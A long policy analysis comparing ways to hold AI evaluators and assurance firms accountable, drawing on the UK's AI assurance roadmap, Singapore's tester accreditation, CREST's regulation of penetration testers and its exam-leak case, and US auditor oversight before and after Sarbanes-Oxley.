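A model's score can vary between runs. Suppose two laboratories give the same model the same 50 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each one on any attempt. Even if both laboratories work perfectly, their scores will differ by 10 percentage points or more in over a third of such comparisons. If each laboratory runs every task ten times, a gap that large will occur in fewer than 1 in 500 comparisons. Repetition therefore solves most of this problem, but it requires more computing and doesn't correct a bad method.

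In January 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains Britain's measurement standards, received £10.5 million to set up a Centre for AI Measurement (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). By September the centre was asking outsiders for evidence to help it decide which testing problems to address first. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) notes that users need to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far those results apply elsewhere. A laboratory accreditor would need the same information.

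Singapore has decided to accredit firms that test AI without waiting for international standards. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported in October that the country's media and technology regulator had announced the scheme. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as Singapore's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and may lead to introductions to customers.

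A short accreditation period makes sense because testing methods change quickly, and charging no fee avoids shutting out small firms. The foundation also states clearly that accreditation covers only a defined set of risks, and that a test doesn't cover later updates or risks that arise when a customer connects the system to other software. However, the published criteria include a commitment to do business in Singapore but not independence from the developers whose systems the firm tests, so the scheme could help buyers find a capable tester without helping them judge whether it is impartial.

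### Three options for Britain

The UK government uses "AI assurance" to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 3 September 2025, counted 524 companies in the whole AI assurance market. It estimated that they contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and could contribute more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removed barriers to using AI. Firms that check other companies' systems made up a fairly small part of the market.

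The forecast deserves some caution because it implies nearly 19-fold growth, whereas techUK, the industry association helping to carry out the plan, has spoken of six-fold growth over the next decade. The government wanted both better checks on AI and a new export industry, and the second aim gives it a reason to avoid rules that would keep firms out.

ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), by the accountants' professional body, sets out the options the department weighed:

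| Option | What someone would assess | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's knowledge, or their skills and experience against a professional standard | Firms can show what their staff know, and practitioners get a career path | Someone has to create the courses and qualifications, while the subject keeps changing |
| Process certification | One procedure, such as a bias audit or a performance test | Firms would soon carry out the same procedure more consistently | It can be slow and expensive, especially for small firms |
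| Accreditation of firms | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | UKAS would provide a recognised mark based on international standards | There are few suitable standards, and they are narrow |

The department chose to begin with individual practitioners, planning a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework that would lead in time to professional certification. It considered a regulated professional authority premature. Tech Monitor reported that the department had rejected process certification for now as too complex, lengthy and expensive, and did not think accrediting firms was viable in the immediate future. The law firm Burges Salmon described process certification and firm accreditation as longer-term goals.

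The government postponed accreditation just as UKAS was preparing to accredit BSI. UKAS could accredit BSI because ISO had written standards for auditing AI management systems, but there are far fewer standards for testing a hiring tool for bias or a model for dangerous abilities.

Starting with people has a drawback, because accreditation is the only one of the three options that assesses a firm's impartiality. A well-qualified auditor can still work for a firm that depends on one client, and a certificate won't help a junior auditor much if a partner wants to soften part of a report.

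Registering individuals would somewhat deter evaluators from writing a lenient report and then leaving to join the developer. If the leniency came to light two years later, they could lose their credential wherever they worked. Losing it would matter to someone who wanted to keep working as an auditor, but probably not to a researcher with a well-paid job at an AI company, which doesn't need to hire registered auditors.

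### A profession under construction

Some of the research behind the plan came from outside government. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), published in July with the Center for Democracy and Technology, looked at how regulation and market demand might turn AI assurance into a profession and which kinds of training and certification practitioners could use. Its seven policy recommendations set out options for professionalising the field. Lara Groves, a senior researcher at the institute, later said its research had found that a professionalised sector would help companies show that their systems are trustworthy. The institute now belongs to the group carrying out the government's plan, which gives it a chance to influence the result.

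That group, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, started work in June 2026, initially for one year. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the technology department convened the consortium, and BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. The other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. Two independent experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith, are also members, and techUK runs an advisory group for industry.

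The consortium has five workstreams, which BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists with what each should produce in the first year:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that practitioners need;
- a voluntary, government-backed code of ethics and a process for registration;
- requirements for the information that assurance providers need from their clients;
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules;
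- recommendations for expanding the profession and eventually gaining formal recognition for it.

BCS thinks people will probably show that they follow the code by joining a professional register. The plan still lacks its most important details: who would investigate complaints, and whether they could remove someone from the register. Without a disciplinary process, the code would add little to what AEF-1 already does for evaluators. The scheme is voluntary, so even with such a process, an auditor removed from the register could keep working unless clients or regulators insisted on registered auditors.

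techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) suggests that certification will probably start with AI auditing, which it calls the most mature part of the market. It also describes why practitioners might welcome some structure. They have no agreed list of skills, no clear career path and no professional body of their own, and many have had to work out how to do the job by themselves.

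Several of the consortium's members stand to gain from the rules they are writing. BSI sells certification, UKAS accredits certifiers, and BCS offers professional credentials. They were invited for their experience, and designing a register requires help from people who have run one, but they are unlikely to conclude that AI assurance needs less certification. The consortium also has observers, but its core members don't include METR, Apollo Research or any other specialist in testing frontier models. BCS estimates that the UK market employs around 12,500 people, and a skills framework written for them may not fit the few hundred specialists in frontier safety very well.

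The workstream on information could be the most useful for AI evaluators. ICAEW reports that the department's examples of what an assurer needs include a system's inputs and outputs, the algorithm behind the model, its parameters and documents describing how the company manages the system. If the consortium turned this into an agreed list, an evaluator could point to it when a client offered only a demonstration and a slide deck, though the client could still refuse to provide more.

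Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, but the plan seems to have survived. Buckley (2026) wrote for techUK on 30 November, in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, that the plan's delivery was "well underway", citing the consortium and NPL's new centre. techUK is a delivery partner, so this account is not independent. The consortium's first-year products are not due until about mid-2027.

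Buckley's paper also identifies a possible source of demand for qualified assessors. Most operators of energy, water and transport systems buy their AI, so they could make good evidence a condition of purchase. If several large operators accepted the same evidence, a supplier could pay for one thorough assessment instead of several superficial ones. Buckley also wants continuous monitoring to replace one-off assessments. This would suit AI better than a yearly visit, but it would give each assessor a longer and more valuable relationship with the client.

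### Guidance for frontier developers

Britain has kept the most capable models largely separate from this plan. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. AISI argued that AI progress had outpaced several methods for managing risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their systems.

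The institute wants to develop best practice with companies and other governments' technical bodies, and thinks this could later inform formal standards. Because it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, it can revise its advice as soon as a method stops working, which would take a standards committee years. But developers are free to ignore the advice, and evaluators who ignore it cannot lose accreditation for doing so.

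Besides giving advice, the institute could help check other evaluators' work, because it has three years of results from testing frontier models. With a developer's permission, it could give an outside evaluator a model it had already examined, withhold its own findings and see what the evaluator missed. The institute's findings would be an imperfect reference, since government testers also miss things. But an evaluator that had the same time and access and still overlooked a serious flaw the institute had found would need to explain why.

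## Penetration testers and the CREST association

Penetration testers in Britain already have the examinations, code of conduct and register that the country's AI assurance plan is meant to create. They break into a client's computer systems, with permission, and report the weaknesses they find. CREST, a British non-profit association, assesses their firms and examines individual testers. It dates from 2006, according to *Ian Glover*, TechTarget's profile of its former president. It has chapters in Asia, Australia and the United States.

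### How far the comparison goes

Penetration testers often start with privileged access, such as a plan of the network and a working account, because a real attacker might obtain it too. SecureBio asks for models without safety filters for the same reason. A penetration test's findings are sensitive because someone who stole them could use them to attack the client before it fixes the faults. Most clients also can't judge the quality of the work. If a report lists only two minor faults, they can't tell whether the system is sound or the tester gave up early.

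Methods change quickly too. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a CREST survey of 26 firms that imitate the methods of particular attackers. Of these firms, 81% used AI beyond experiments, and 65% expected it to support at least 40% of their tasks within a year. None of the 11 regulated firms that answered a question about autonomy let AI carry out tests by itself.

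However, penetration testers tend to gain less from leniency than AI evaluators do, because their clients' incentives differ. A bank with a security flaw may lose its own money, so it usually wants the tester to find the flaw, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company that built it. Some penetration testing clients, though, only want a clean report to show a customer.

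Penetration testers also rarely publish their results. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) bars members from disclosing results without the client's approval, unless the law, a regulator or the owner of a testing scheme requires it. An AI evaluator under a similar rule would usually need the developer's permission to publish results.

### Joining CREST and staying in

A firm that wants to join submits its procedures for quality, data handling and testing, and CREST audits them. Members resubmit their documents every year, and CREST may reassess them fully every three years. Individual testers sit CREST's examinations, which can include practical tasks.

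CREST recruits its examiners from member firms. This is hard to avoid because those firms employ the people who know the subject, but it means examiners may assess their own colleagues or a competitor's staff. CREST's *Conflict of Interest & Impartiality Policy* (2025) lists both situations as threats to impartiality, along with coaching candidates and making crib sheets.

Under the code, members must declare any personal gain from proposed work, accept only assignments they are competent to do, and document the scope of each test, including exclusions. If a client overrules their advice in a way that would cause danger or loss, they must explain the likely consequences in writing. AI evaluators could usefully copy this rule. If a developer allowed three days for a test that needed three weeks, the evaluator would have to tell the developer in writing what it expected to miss.

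The full code applies only to work that a member does under CREST's name. Members can also sell tests that the full code doesn't cover, provided that the tender or contract makes this clear. A client that chose a firm for its CREST membership should therefore check the contract to see whether the full code applies to its test.

Clients can complain to CREST if they can't settle a dispute with the firm. Under CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025), its head of governance investigates and its chief executive oversees the investigation. CREST asks the firm to agree to the process and lets it answer an initial report. CREST may also bring in outside experts to review its recommendations, but the firm has to agree to those as well.

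CREST can suspend or expel a firm, bar its staff from examinations and reclaim the cost of the investigation. A firm facing suspension or expulsion can appeal to CREST's International Council, which the members elect. CREST keeps the details of complaints confidential, and a firm's other clients may never hear about a complaint that ends in a list of improvements. This confidentiality limits the damage to a careless firm's reputation, which is a large part of *L* in the inequality from the first section.

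Complaints are also a poor way to detect bad testing. A client will notice a late report or a crashed server, but probably won't notice a weakness that the tester missed until somebody exploits it.

### Government and banks as buyers

CREST's examinations mattered because a large buyer required them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approves firms to test public bodies and critical infrastructure under a scheme called CHECK. CHECK is mandatory for public-sector systems with classified data (Cradduck, 2025, *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025*).

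Until recently, CHECK testers had to pass an examination from CREST or another approved body, such as The Cyber Scheme. Firms that wanted government work had to employ people who had passed. CREST could therefore raise the standard for entry without any legal power over the trade. If no important buyer had cared about the examinations, firms could have ignored them and sold cheaper tests.

CREST also worked with the Bank of England and the government to develop STAR and CBEST, schemes for more demanding tests. CBEST tests financial institutions with simulated attacks based on intelligence about real attackers. CREST's code requires members to staff each such scheme with people who hold the required certificates.

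CHECK adds a form of inspection that CREST's own rules lack. Under the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), a firm's contract with its customer must allow the firm to give the NCSC a copy of the report. The report must list any restrictions the customer imposed and any advice the customer rejected about an unsuitable test. In *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, Cradduck (2025) tells testers to expect frequent, detailed reviews of their reports.

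| Question | CREST membership | CHECK |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | CREST, with councils that members elect | The NCSC, using an outside body's titles for staff |
| Who may practise? | Anyone may test, but only assessed firms may call themselves members | Approved firms with qualified, security-cleared staff |
| Who checks the work? | CREST reviews procedures and investigates complaints | The NCSC can also review finished reports |
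| Who can punish? | CREST, with an appeal to its elected council | The NCSC, which decides who belongs to the scheme |
| Who chooses and pays the tester? | The client | The client |

An NCSC reviewer can spot a badly explained finding or a test that ignored half the agreed scope, but only a back-check would reveal a weakness the tester missed.

### The leaked examination notes

In August 2020, documents about CREST's examinations for infrastructure and web application testers appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. They carried the branding of NCC Group, a Manchester security company and CREST member. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* reported that the leak included multiple-choice questions with answers. The Register had quoted one file that offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time".

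The government had an interest in the matter because it accepted these certificates from people who led CHECK tests, so somebody who had cheated could have been put in charge of testing a ministry's systems.

Mark Turner, who chaired CREST's British branch, was also a director of NCC Group, so he withdrew from the case. CREST appointed an investigator with no previous connection to itself, NCC Group or the security industry. According to Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*, the investigator reviewed about 400 files, interviewed 22 people in confidence and ordered a detailed review of NCC Group's training material. The NCSC carried out its own inquiry.

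After a year, CREST concluded that some of NCC Group's employees and candidates had broken its code and their confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. One employee had improperly discussed the examinations, and another person had written notes based on them. The investigator found worrying content in 25 of the files. According to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal*, nobody established who had posted the files.

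CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as the employer. NCC Group (2021) accepted CREST's requirements and emphasised the findings that there was no evidence that the company had known about or condoned the breaches, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

CREST could easily have found nothing odd in candidates' results even if the crib notes had helped, so its finding about candidates is weaker than it sounds. Suppose half of all candidates normally pass, and the notes raised the pass rate to 60% among 40 people who saw them. An ordinary statistical test would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

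CREST decided that the breaches did not meet its threshold for expulsion. It imposed new security and process requirements on NCC Group, updated the examinations, promised clearer guidance on training, and began adding declarations about training material to its accreditation process. The current code forbids members from revealing examination content in their own training and requires them to report suspected leaks.

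### Elected competitors as judges

The investigator gathered the facts, but a panel from CREST's executive, which the member firms had elected, considered his report and recommended what to do. Critics had questioned CREST's relationship with NCC Group before the leak became public.

Ian Glover, then CREST's president, called the response "entirely proportionate". He pointed out that members of every size paid the same fee, a rule CREST had adopted to help avoid conflicts of interest. It's a good rule, and the AI Evaluator Forum could copy it if it ever charges its members. But a large firm can matter to an association in other ways. It probably sends more candidates to the examinations and can supply more examiners. In this case, one of the firm's directors also chaired CREST's British branch.

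The panel's members could have been biased for or against NCC Group. Their firms competed with NCC Group and might have won some of its clients if CREST had expelled it. But they might also have worried that revision notes were circulating among their own staff, and so preferred not to set a harsh precedent.

CREST published its conclusions but not the investigator's full report. *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (2021), a satirical prize nomination from the Pwnie Awards, mocked CREST for treating the full report as confidential because of how the investigator had collected the evidence. Confidential interviews were a sensible way to get people to talk, but they left outsiders unable to tell whether the panel had been lenient. CREST could have reduced this problem by letting people from outside the industry choose the penalty as well.

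The mild outcome may well have been right, given that the known breaches had ended by 2014, and one case can't show that CREST favours large members. It does show that an association's discipline is weakest against powerful members. An association loses almost nothing by expelling a small, little-known firm, but accusing a powerful member means judging people who help run the association.

Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Muncaster that the industry lacked accountability for individuals, firms and certification bodies. The SANS Institute, which sells its own certifications, suggested that outside bodies should accredit and frequently audit certifiers.

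CREST's current rules make it harder for members to voice such criticism. The code forbids them to disparage CREST, and CREST alone decides what counts as disparagement. A member that thought a future investigation was too lenient would take a risk by saying so publicly.

### Chartered titles

The UK Cyber Security Council, a body with more public standing, has since taken over part of CREST's role. The government commissioned the council, which became independent in March 2021 and received a Royal Charter, a formal grant of status from the Crown, in 2022. The council sets professional standards, licenses other organisations to assess people against them and keeps a register of those who pass.

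The NCSC replaced CHECK's approved examinations with the Council's titles. According to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*, team leaders needed at least the Principal title by 31 March 2025, and team members needed the lower Practitioner title by 31 March 2026. Applicants must show non-technical competence as well as technical skill.

CREST still has a role in deciding who qualifies as a tester. In June 2024 the UK Cyber Security Council licensed CREST and The Cyber Scheme to award Principal and Chartered titles in security testing. A year later, the Council (2025) confirmed that testers with its titles must also hold a valid technical certificate from one of those two bodies. According to CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)*, they must pass a recognised examination every three years to keep the title.

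CREST still examines testers, but it now answers to the Council for how it awards the titles. In 2020 the main outside pressure on CREST was that the NCSC might stop accepting its certificates. Applicants can choose between the two licensed bodies, so the Council also has to make sure that neither sets a lower standard than the other. Medical device manufacturers could choose among notified bodies in the same way.

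The Council is "the self-regulatory body" for the profession, in the words of the NCSC's standard, rather than a public regulator. The Engineering Council's *UK Cyber Security Council begins as independent body* (2021) described it as accountable only to its trustees. The government consulted in 2022 on whether to regulate the profession and decided against it "at this stage", as Computer Weekly's *Government won't regulate on professional cyber standards* reported. A tester without a title can therefore still work for private clients that don't ask for one.

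The Cyber Scheme (2026) asked Parliament in January to write the Council's titles into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. This would give more employers a reason to look for the titles, and would also benefit The Cyber Scheme, which sells the examinations.

### A quick module on AI

CREST can write rules faster than most standards bodies. It published principles for the use of AI in March 2026 and a charter in June, and on 28 July it added an optional AI module to its accreditation for penetration testing. By comparison, the first international overview of AI system testing took five years.

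*New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the module for AI-enabled penetration testing comes under CREST's complaints and disciplinary processes. This gives the module more force than the charter, which over 100 organisations, including NCC Group, have signed. Ten firms had passed the module by 3 September, according to *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026).

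CREST granted ten accreditations in just over five weeks, which could mean that the firms were well prepared or that the assessment was light. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, had said that a launch would mean less if members took several more months to qualify. The module covers whether a firm uses AI responsibly and securely. This is useful to a client worried about its data, but a firm could pass and still use AI that misses serious weaknesses.

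### Whether members do better tests

CREST's assessments and examinations are reasonable evidence that a member can test competently, but they don't measure whether members find more weaknesses than other firms do. CREST warns in its code that it "does not underwrite the result" of members' work.

Counting the weaknesses in members' and non-members' reports wouldn't settle the question. Members may test larger systems with more to find, or systems that previous testers have already helped to secure. Good firms may also be more likely to join, in which case membership would help a buyer choose without improving anyone's work. Researchers comparing members and non-members of a chemical industry association have faced similar problems.

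An experiment would better show whether CREST members find more weaknesses than non-members. Researchers could set up copies of a fictional company's network with 20 known weaknesses in each, hire member and non-member firms to test them, and count the weaknesses each firm found. This would be easier than planting faults in an AI model, because researchers can confirm beforehand that each weakness lets an attacker in.

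If members found 70% of the weaknesses on average and non-members 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points among firms in each group, the experiment would need about 36 firms of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 72 tests would cost £720,000, assuming £10,000 each. The fictional company would also have to look real, because a firm that recognised the experiment would probably send its best people.

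## Financial auditors before and after public oversight

American financial auditors ran a system similar to CREST's until 2002, and researchers know much more about its effects than about those of CREST's. For 25 years, audit firms wrote their own auditing standards and reviewed one another's work. Congress then created a public inspector to oversee them.

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accepted accounting principles and gives an opinion that investors rely on. US law has required audits of public companies since the 1930s. The company hires and pays its own auditor, as with AI audits under the Illinois act.

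### Firms reviewing firms

In the 1970s, bankruptcies and bribery scandals led Congress to consider regulating auditors directly. The profession's association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), responded by organising its own supervision, in consultation with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market. *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the resulting system. An AICPA board drawn mostly from audit firms wrote the auditing standards. Firms that audited public companies had to be reviewed by other accountants every three years. A five-member Public Oversight Board, financed by the firms' dues, oversaw the reviews, but AICPA committees made the decisions.

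The firm under review usually chose its reviewer. In *The credibility of self-regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) examined 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, 914 of which were done by another audit firm. Reciprocal reviews were not allowed, and Hilary and Lennox found none. Reviewers interviewed staff, read a sample of audit files and judged the firm's system of quality control.

Only seven of the 1,001 reviews (0.7%) ended in an adverse opinion, and another 34 (3.4%) in a "modified" one, which meant serious weaknesses. The other 960 firms passed, though reviewers listed at least one significant weakness in just over half of those. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness (2000), which the Oversight Board had set up, wanted more specific standards. According to GAO, the panel believed the existing ones were so general that firms with weak practices could still pass.

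Firms that failed a review were rarely punished. In the year to June 2001, the committee in charge of the reviews ordered 103 major corrective actions, such as extra training or having a consultant check accounts before the firm issued its opinion. The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) describes one expulsion, of a firm that had received an adverse opinion in 1999 and then failed to make the improvements it had agreed to. The process, including the appeal, took until February 2002.

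Peer review still gave clients some information. In the year after a clean review, meaning one that found no significant weaknesses, a firm's number of public clients rose by 3.5% on average. After a modified or adverse opinion it fell by 6.8%, though that figure comes from only 41 firms and is rather uncertain. Hilary and Lennox found no such pattern in the year before the reviews, which suggests that clients were reacting to the opinions and not to what they already knew. Firms with clean reviews were also less likely to have audited accounts that led to SEC enforcement action.

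But reviewers had reason to be lenient. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found that firms were more likely to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion. A strict reviewer could lose the next review, much as a strict auditor could lose a client. Reviewers also gave harsher opinions to firms they competed with, but the data don't establish whether rivals were too harsh or other reviewers too lenient.

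### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, the fifth-largest audit firm, audited the energy company Enron. In November 2001 Deloitte & Touche was finishing its three-yearly review of Andersen. Less than a week before the closing meeting, Enron announced that it would correct its accounts for the previous four years, and investors soon sued Andersen.

Deloitte extended its peer review of Andersen to include a sample of audits from the Houston office, which had handled Enron, and Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transactions involved. But it did not look at the Enron audits, because peer reviews normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit.

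Enron filed for bankruptcy in December. A month later Andersen announced that it had passed. Deloitte had reviewed 240 audits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*, and its previous review in 1998 had reported no problems either. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) lists the faults that Deloitte did mention: poor documentation of some procedures, and shortcomings in Andersen's communications with clients' audit committees and in the letters it obtained from their managers. The Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours on the review and agreed with the result. (The board's chairman, Charles Bowsher, had been an Andersen partner until 1981, though a gap of 20 years would satisfy any reasonable cooling-off rule.)

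The sample was large enough to catch bad audits. If 2% of a firm's audits were seriously bad, a random sample of 240 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one. The problem was the exclusion of audits that had led to lawsuits, because people mostly sue over audits that seem to have gone wrong. A separate AICPA committee dealt with those audits, but it seldom read the files and did not meet the people who had done the work. It relied largely on public documents and on colleagues the firm sent to answer questions. The AICPA's ethics division could discipline individuals, but it generally waited two or three years for lawsuits to end, and it couldn't compel anyone to testify.

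Deloitte's opinion may have been correct about what it covered, which was Andersen's system of quality control. It gave no assurance about any single audit. An investor who read that Andersen had passed "the most extensive peer review in the firm's history" would probably not have made that distinction.

### How the firms held back the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board had tried to look more closely at the largest firms. In December 1999 the SEC asked it to check whether they were obeying the rules on independence from clients. Two weeks after the board agreed, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had found more than 8,000 violations, some far more serious than others.

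In May 2000 the AICPA section that financed the board refused to pay for the reviews. The five largest firms agreed to a smaller version the next month, but by January 2002 they had not provided documents the board had requested in July 2001. A charter adopted in 2001 capped the board's budget at $5.2 million. The board told GAO that the idea of a cap had come from the AICPA and at least one of those five firms.

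The board voted to disband on 20 January 2002, after the SEC had negotiated a replacement with the profession without consulting the board. The firms that funded the board had done much to make it ineffective, and the SEC cited that ineffectiveness as one reason for the new system it formally proposed that year.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Andersen soon admitted shredding documents about Enron, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had long stopped auditing. After another large accounting fraud, at the telecommunications company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body with legal powers. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget.

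| Question | Before 2002 | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | A board of the AICPA | The PCAOB, with the SEC's approval |
| Who may practise? | Licensed accountants whose firms belong to an AICPA section | Firms registered with the PCAOB |
| Who checks the work? | Another firm, usually chosen by the firm under review | PCAOB inspectors, every year for firms with more than 100 public clients and at least every three years for the rest |
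| Who can punish? | The AICPA, mainly through training or expulsion, as well as the SEC and state licensing boards | The PCAOB can also fine firms and individuals or bar them from auditing public companies |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The company, often in practice its managers | The company pays, but a committee of independent directors chooses |

Public companies fund the PCAOB through a mandatory levy based on their market value. Audit firms therefore can't stop an investigation by withholding dues, as they did in 2000.

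The act also bars auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, financial system design and internal audit. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it, so a strict audit could have cost the firm more than the audit fee.

The partners who lead and review an audit must hand it over after five years. The Oversight Board had recommended replacing the whole firm every seven years. Partner rotation mostly deals with personal loyalty, because the new partner still works for a firm that wants to keep the client.

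Under the cooling-off rule, an audit firm can't audit a company for a time if someone who worked on the company's audit becomes its chief executive, finance chief or head of accounting within a year. This gives the firm a strong reason to watch where its staff go. The rule covers only a few top jobs, so a similar one for AI would probably not have applied to the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic unless it also covered research posts.

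The audit committee, made up of independent directors, decides whether to hire, keep or dismiss the auditor. Independent directors have less to hide than the managers who prepared the accounts, but the directors still represent the company under audit. The watchdog group POGO argues in *Accounting's Big Lie* that the 2002 reforms did not fix auditing's fundamental problem.

### Whether inspection improved audits

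Early PCAOB inspections found errors. Lennox and Pittman cite work by Hermanson and colleagues on 316 inspection reports about small audit firms, issued up to June 2006, which found that 22 inspections (7%) led a client to correct its published accounts. They also cite Gunny and Zhang, who found that when inspectors reported breaches of accounting rules, the audit firm's clients tended to have less reliable earnings figures. Gunny and Zhang found no significant link of that kind for peer reviews. This does not fit easily with Hilary and Lennox's finding about SEC enforcement, perhaps because the two studies measured audit quality differently.

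Clients seem to have learned less from the new inspectors than from the old reviewers. Lennox and Pittman studied 545 PCAOB reports and found that the number of faults in a report did not predict whether the firm gained or lost business. They attribute this to the way the PCAOB reports. It lists faults in particular audits but gives no overall grade, and the act keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. That secrecy encourages firms to fix problems, which may help investors more than published criticism would, but it makes a good firm harder to recognise.

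None of these results shows whether the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) comes closer by comparing the overseas auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB could inspect only some of these auditors, because some governments, including China's, long refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits.

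This is probably the best evidence that public inspection works, although countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways that affect audits. Auditors could also be issuing extra warnings to protect themselves, but that would not explain the result on profits.

### Deficiency rates

The PCAOB's best-known figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

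| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

As the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG, a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts are materially wrong. The auditor may have skipped a test that the company would have passed. BDO's rate of 34% therefore doesn't mean that a third of its clients published false accounts. Inspectors also choose most audits because they look risky, so the rate for all of a firm's audits could be much lower.

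Comparisons between firms are also unreliable. The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each of the four largest firms, the Big Four, in 2025. The difference between EY's 5% (three audits) and KPMG's 13% (eight audits) could easily be due to chance.

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 14,000 and suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. It notes that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and that the PCAOB published no study explaining the improvement, although it had published one the year before. The four reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, with EY's last, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, so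 the delays might mean that some findings were dropped, though the post describes this as speculation.

EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. There are also reasons to doubt that the PCAOB favoured the Big Four. BDO and Grant Thornton improved sharply too, and the Big Four's combined rate had been as low as 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. These figures could result from either better audits or gentler inspections.

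The PCAOB could separate the two by mixing audit files from 2022 and 2025, removing the names and dates as far as possible, and having the same inspectors grade them all. Any regulator of AI evaluators that publishes a failure rate should plan a test like this from the start.

### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

KPMG had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential documents with him, including a list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. People still at the PCAOB leaked further lists over the next two years. According to the SEC's 2019 order against the firm, KPMG staff used the 2016 list to go back over completed audits before the inspectors arrived.

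The scheme ended in early 2017, when a partner who had heard that the inspectors would be looking at her audit reported it. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed several partners, including the head of its US audit practice. In June 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty. The penalty also covered KPMG auditors' separate offence of sharing answers to internal training tests, much as the notes from NCC Group had helped people prepare for CREST's examinations.

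The affair is embarrassing for supporters of public oversight. A regulator needs inspectors who understand audits, and audit firms can offer them better jobs. The act's cooling-off rule covered auditors who joined their clients but not inspectors who joined audit firms. A public body that checked AI evaluators would need cooling-off rules for both kinds of move. It could also make leaks less useful by choosing some of its cases only days before an inspection.

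The outcome still compares well with those under peer review. The scheme helped KPMG only because the inspections mattered, and the SEC could impose a penalty nearly ten times the old Oversight Board's annual budget.

### Costs and a market of four firms

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the act. Those that left tended to be worse than those that stayed, which made the loss less serious. Their former clients' new auditors were also more willing to warn that a company might fail. Companies complained most about the cost of a separate requirement that auditors also report on larger companies' financial controls. Small companies found the cost of the new rules hardest to bear.

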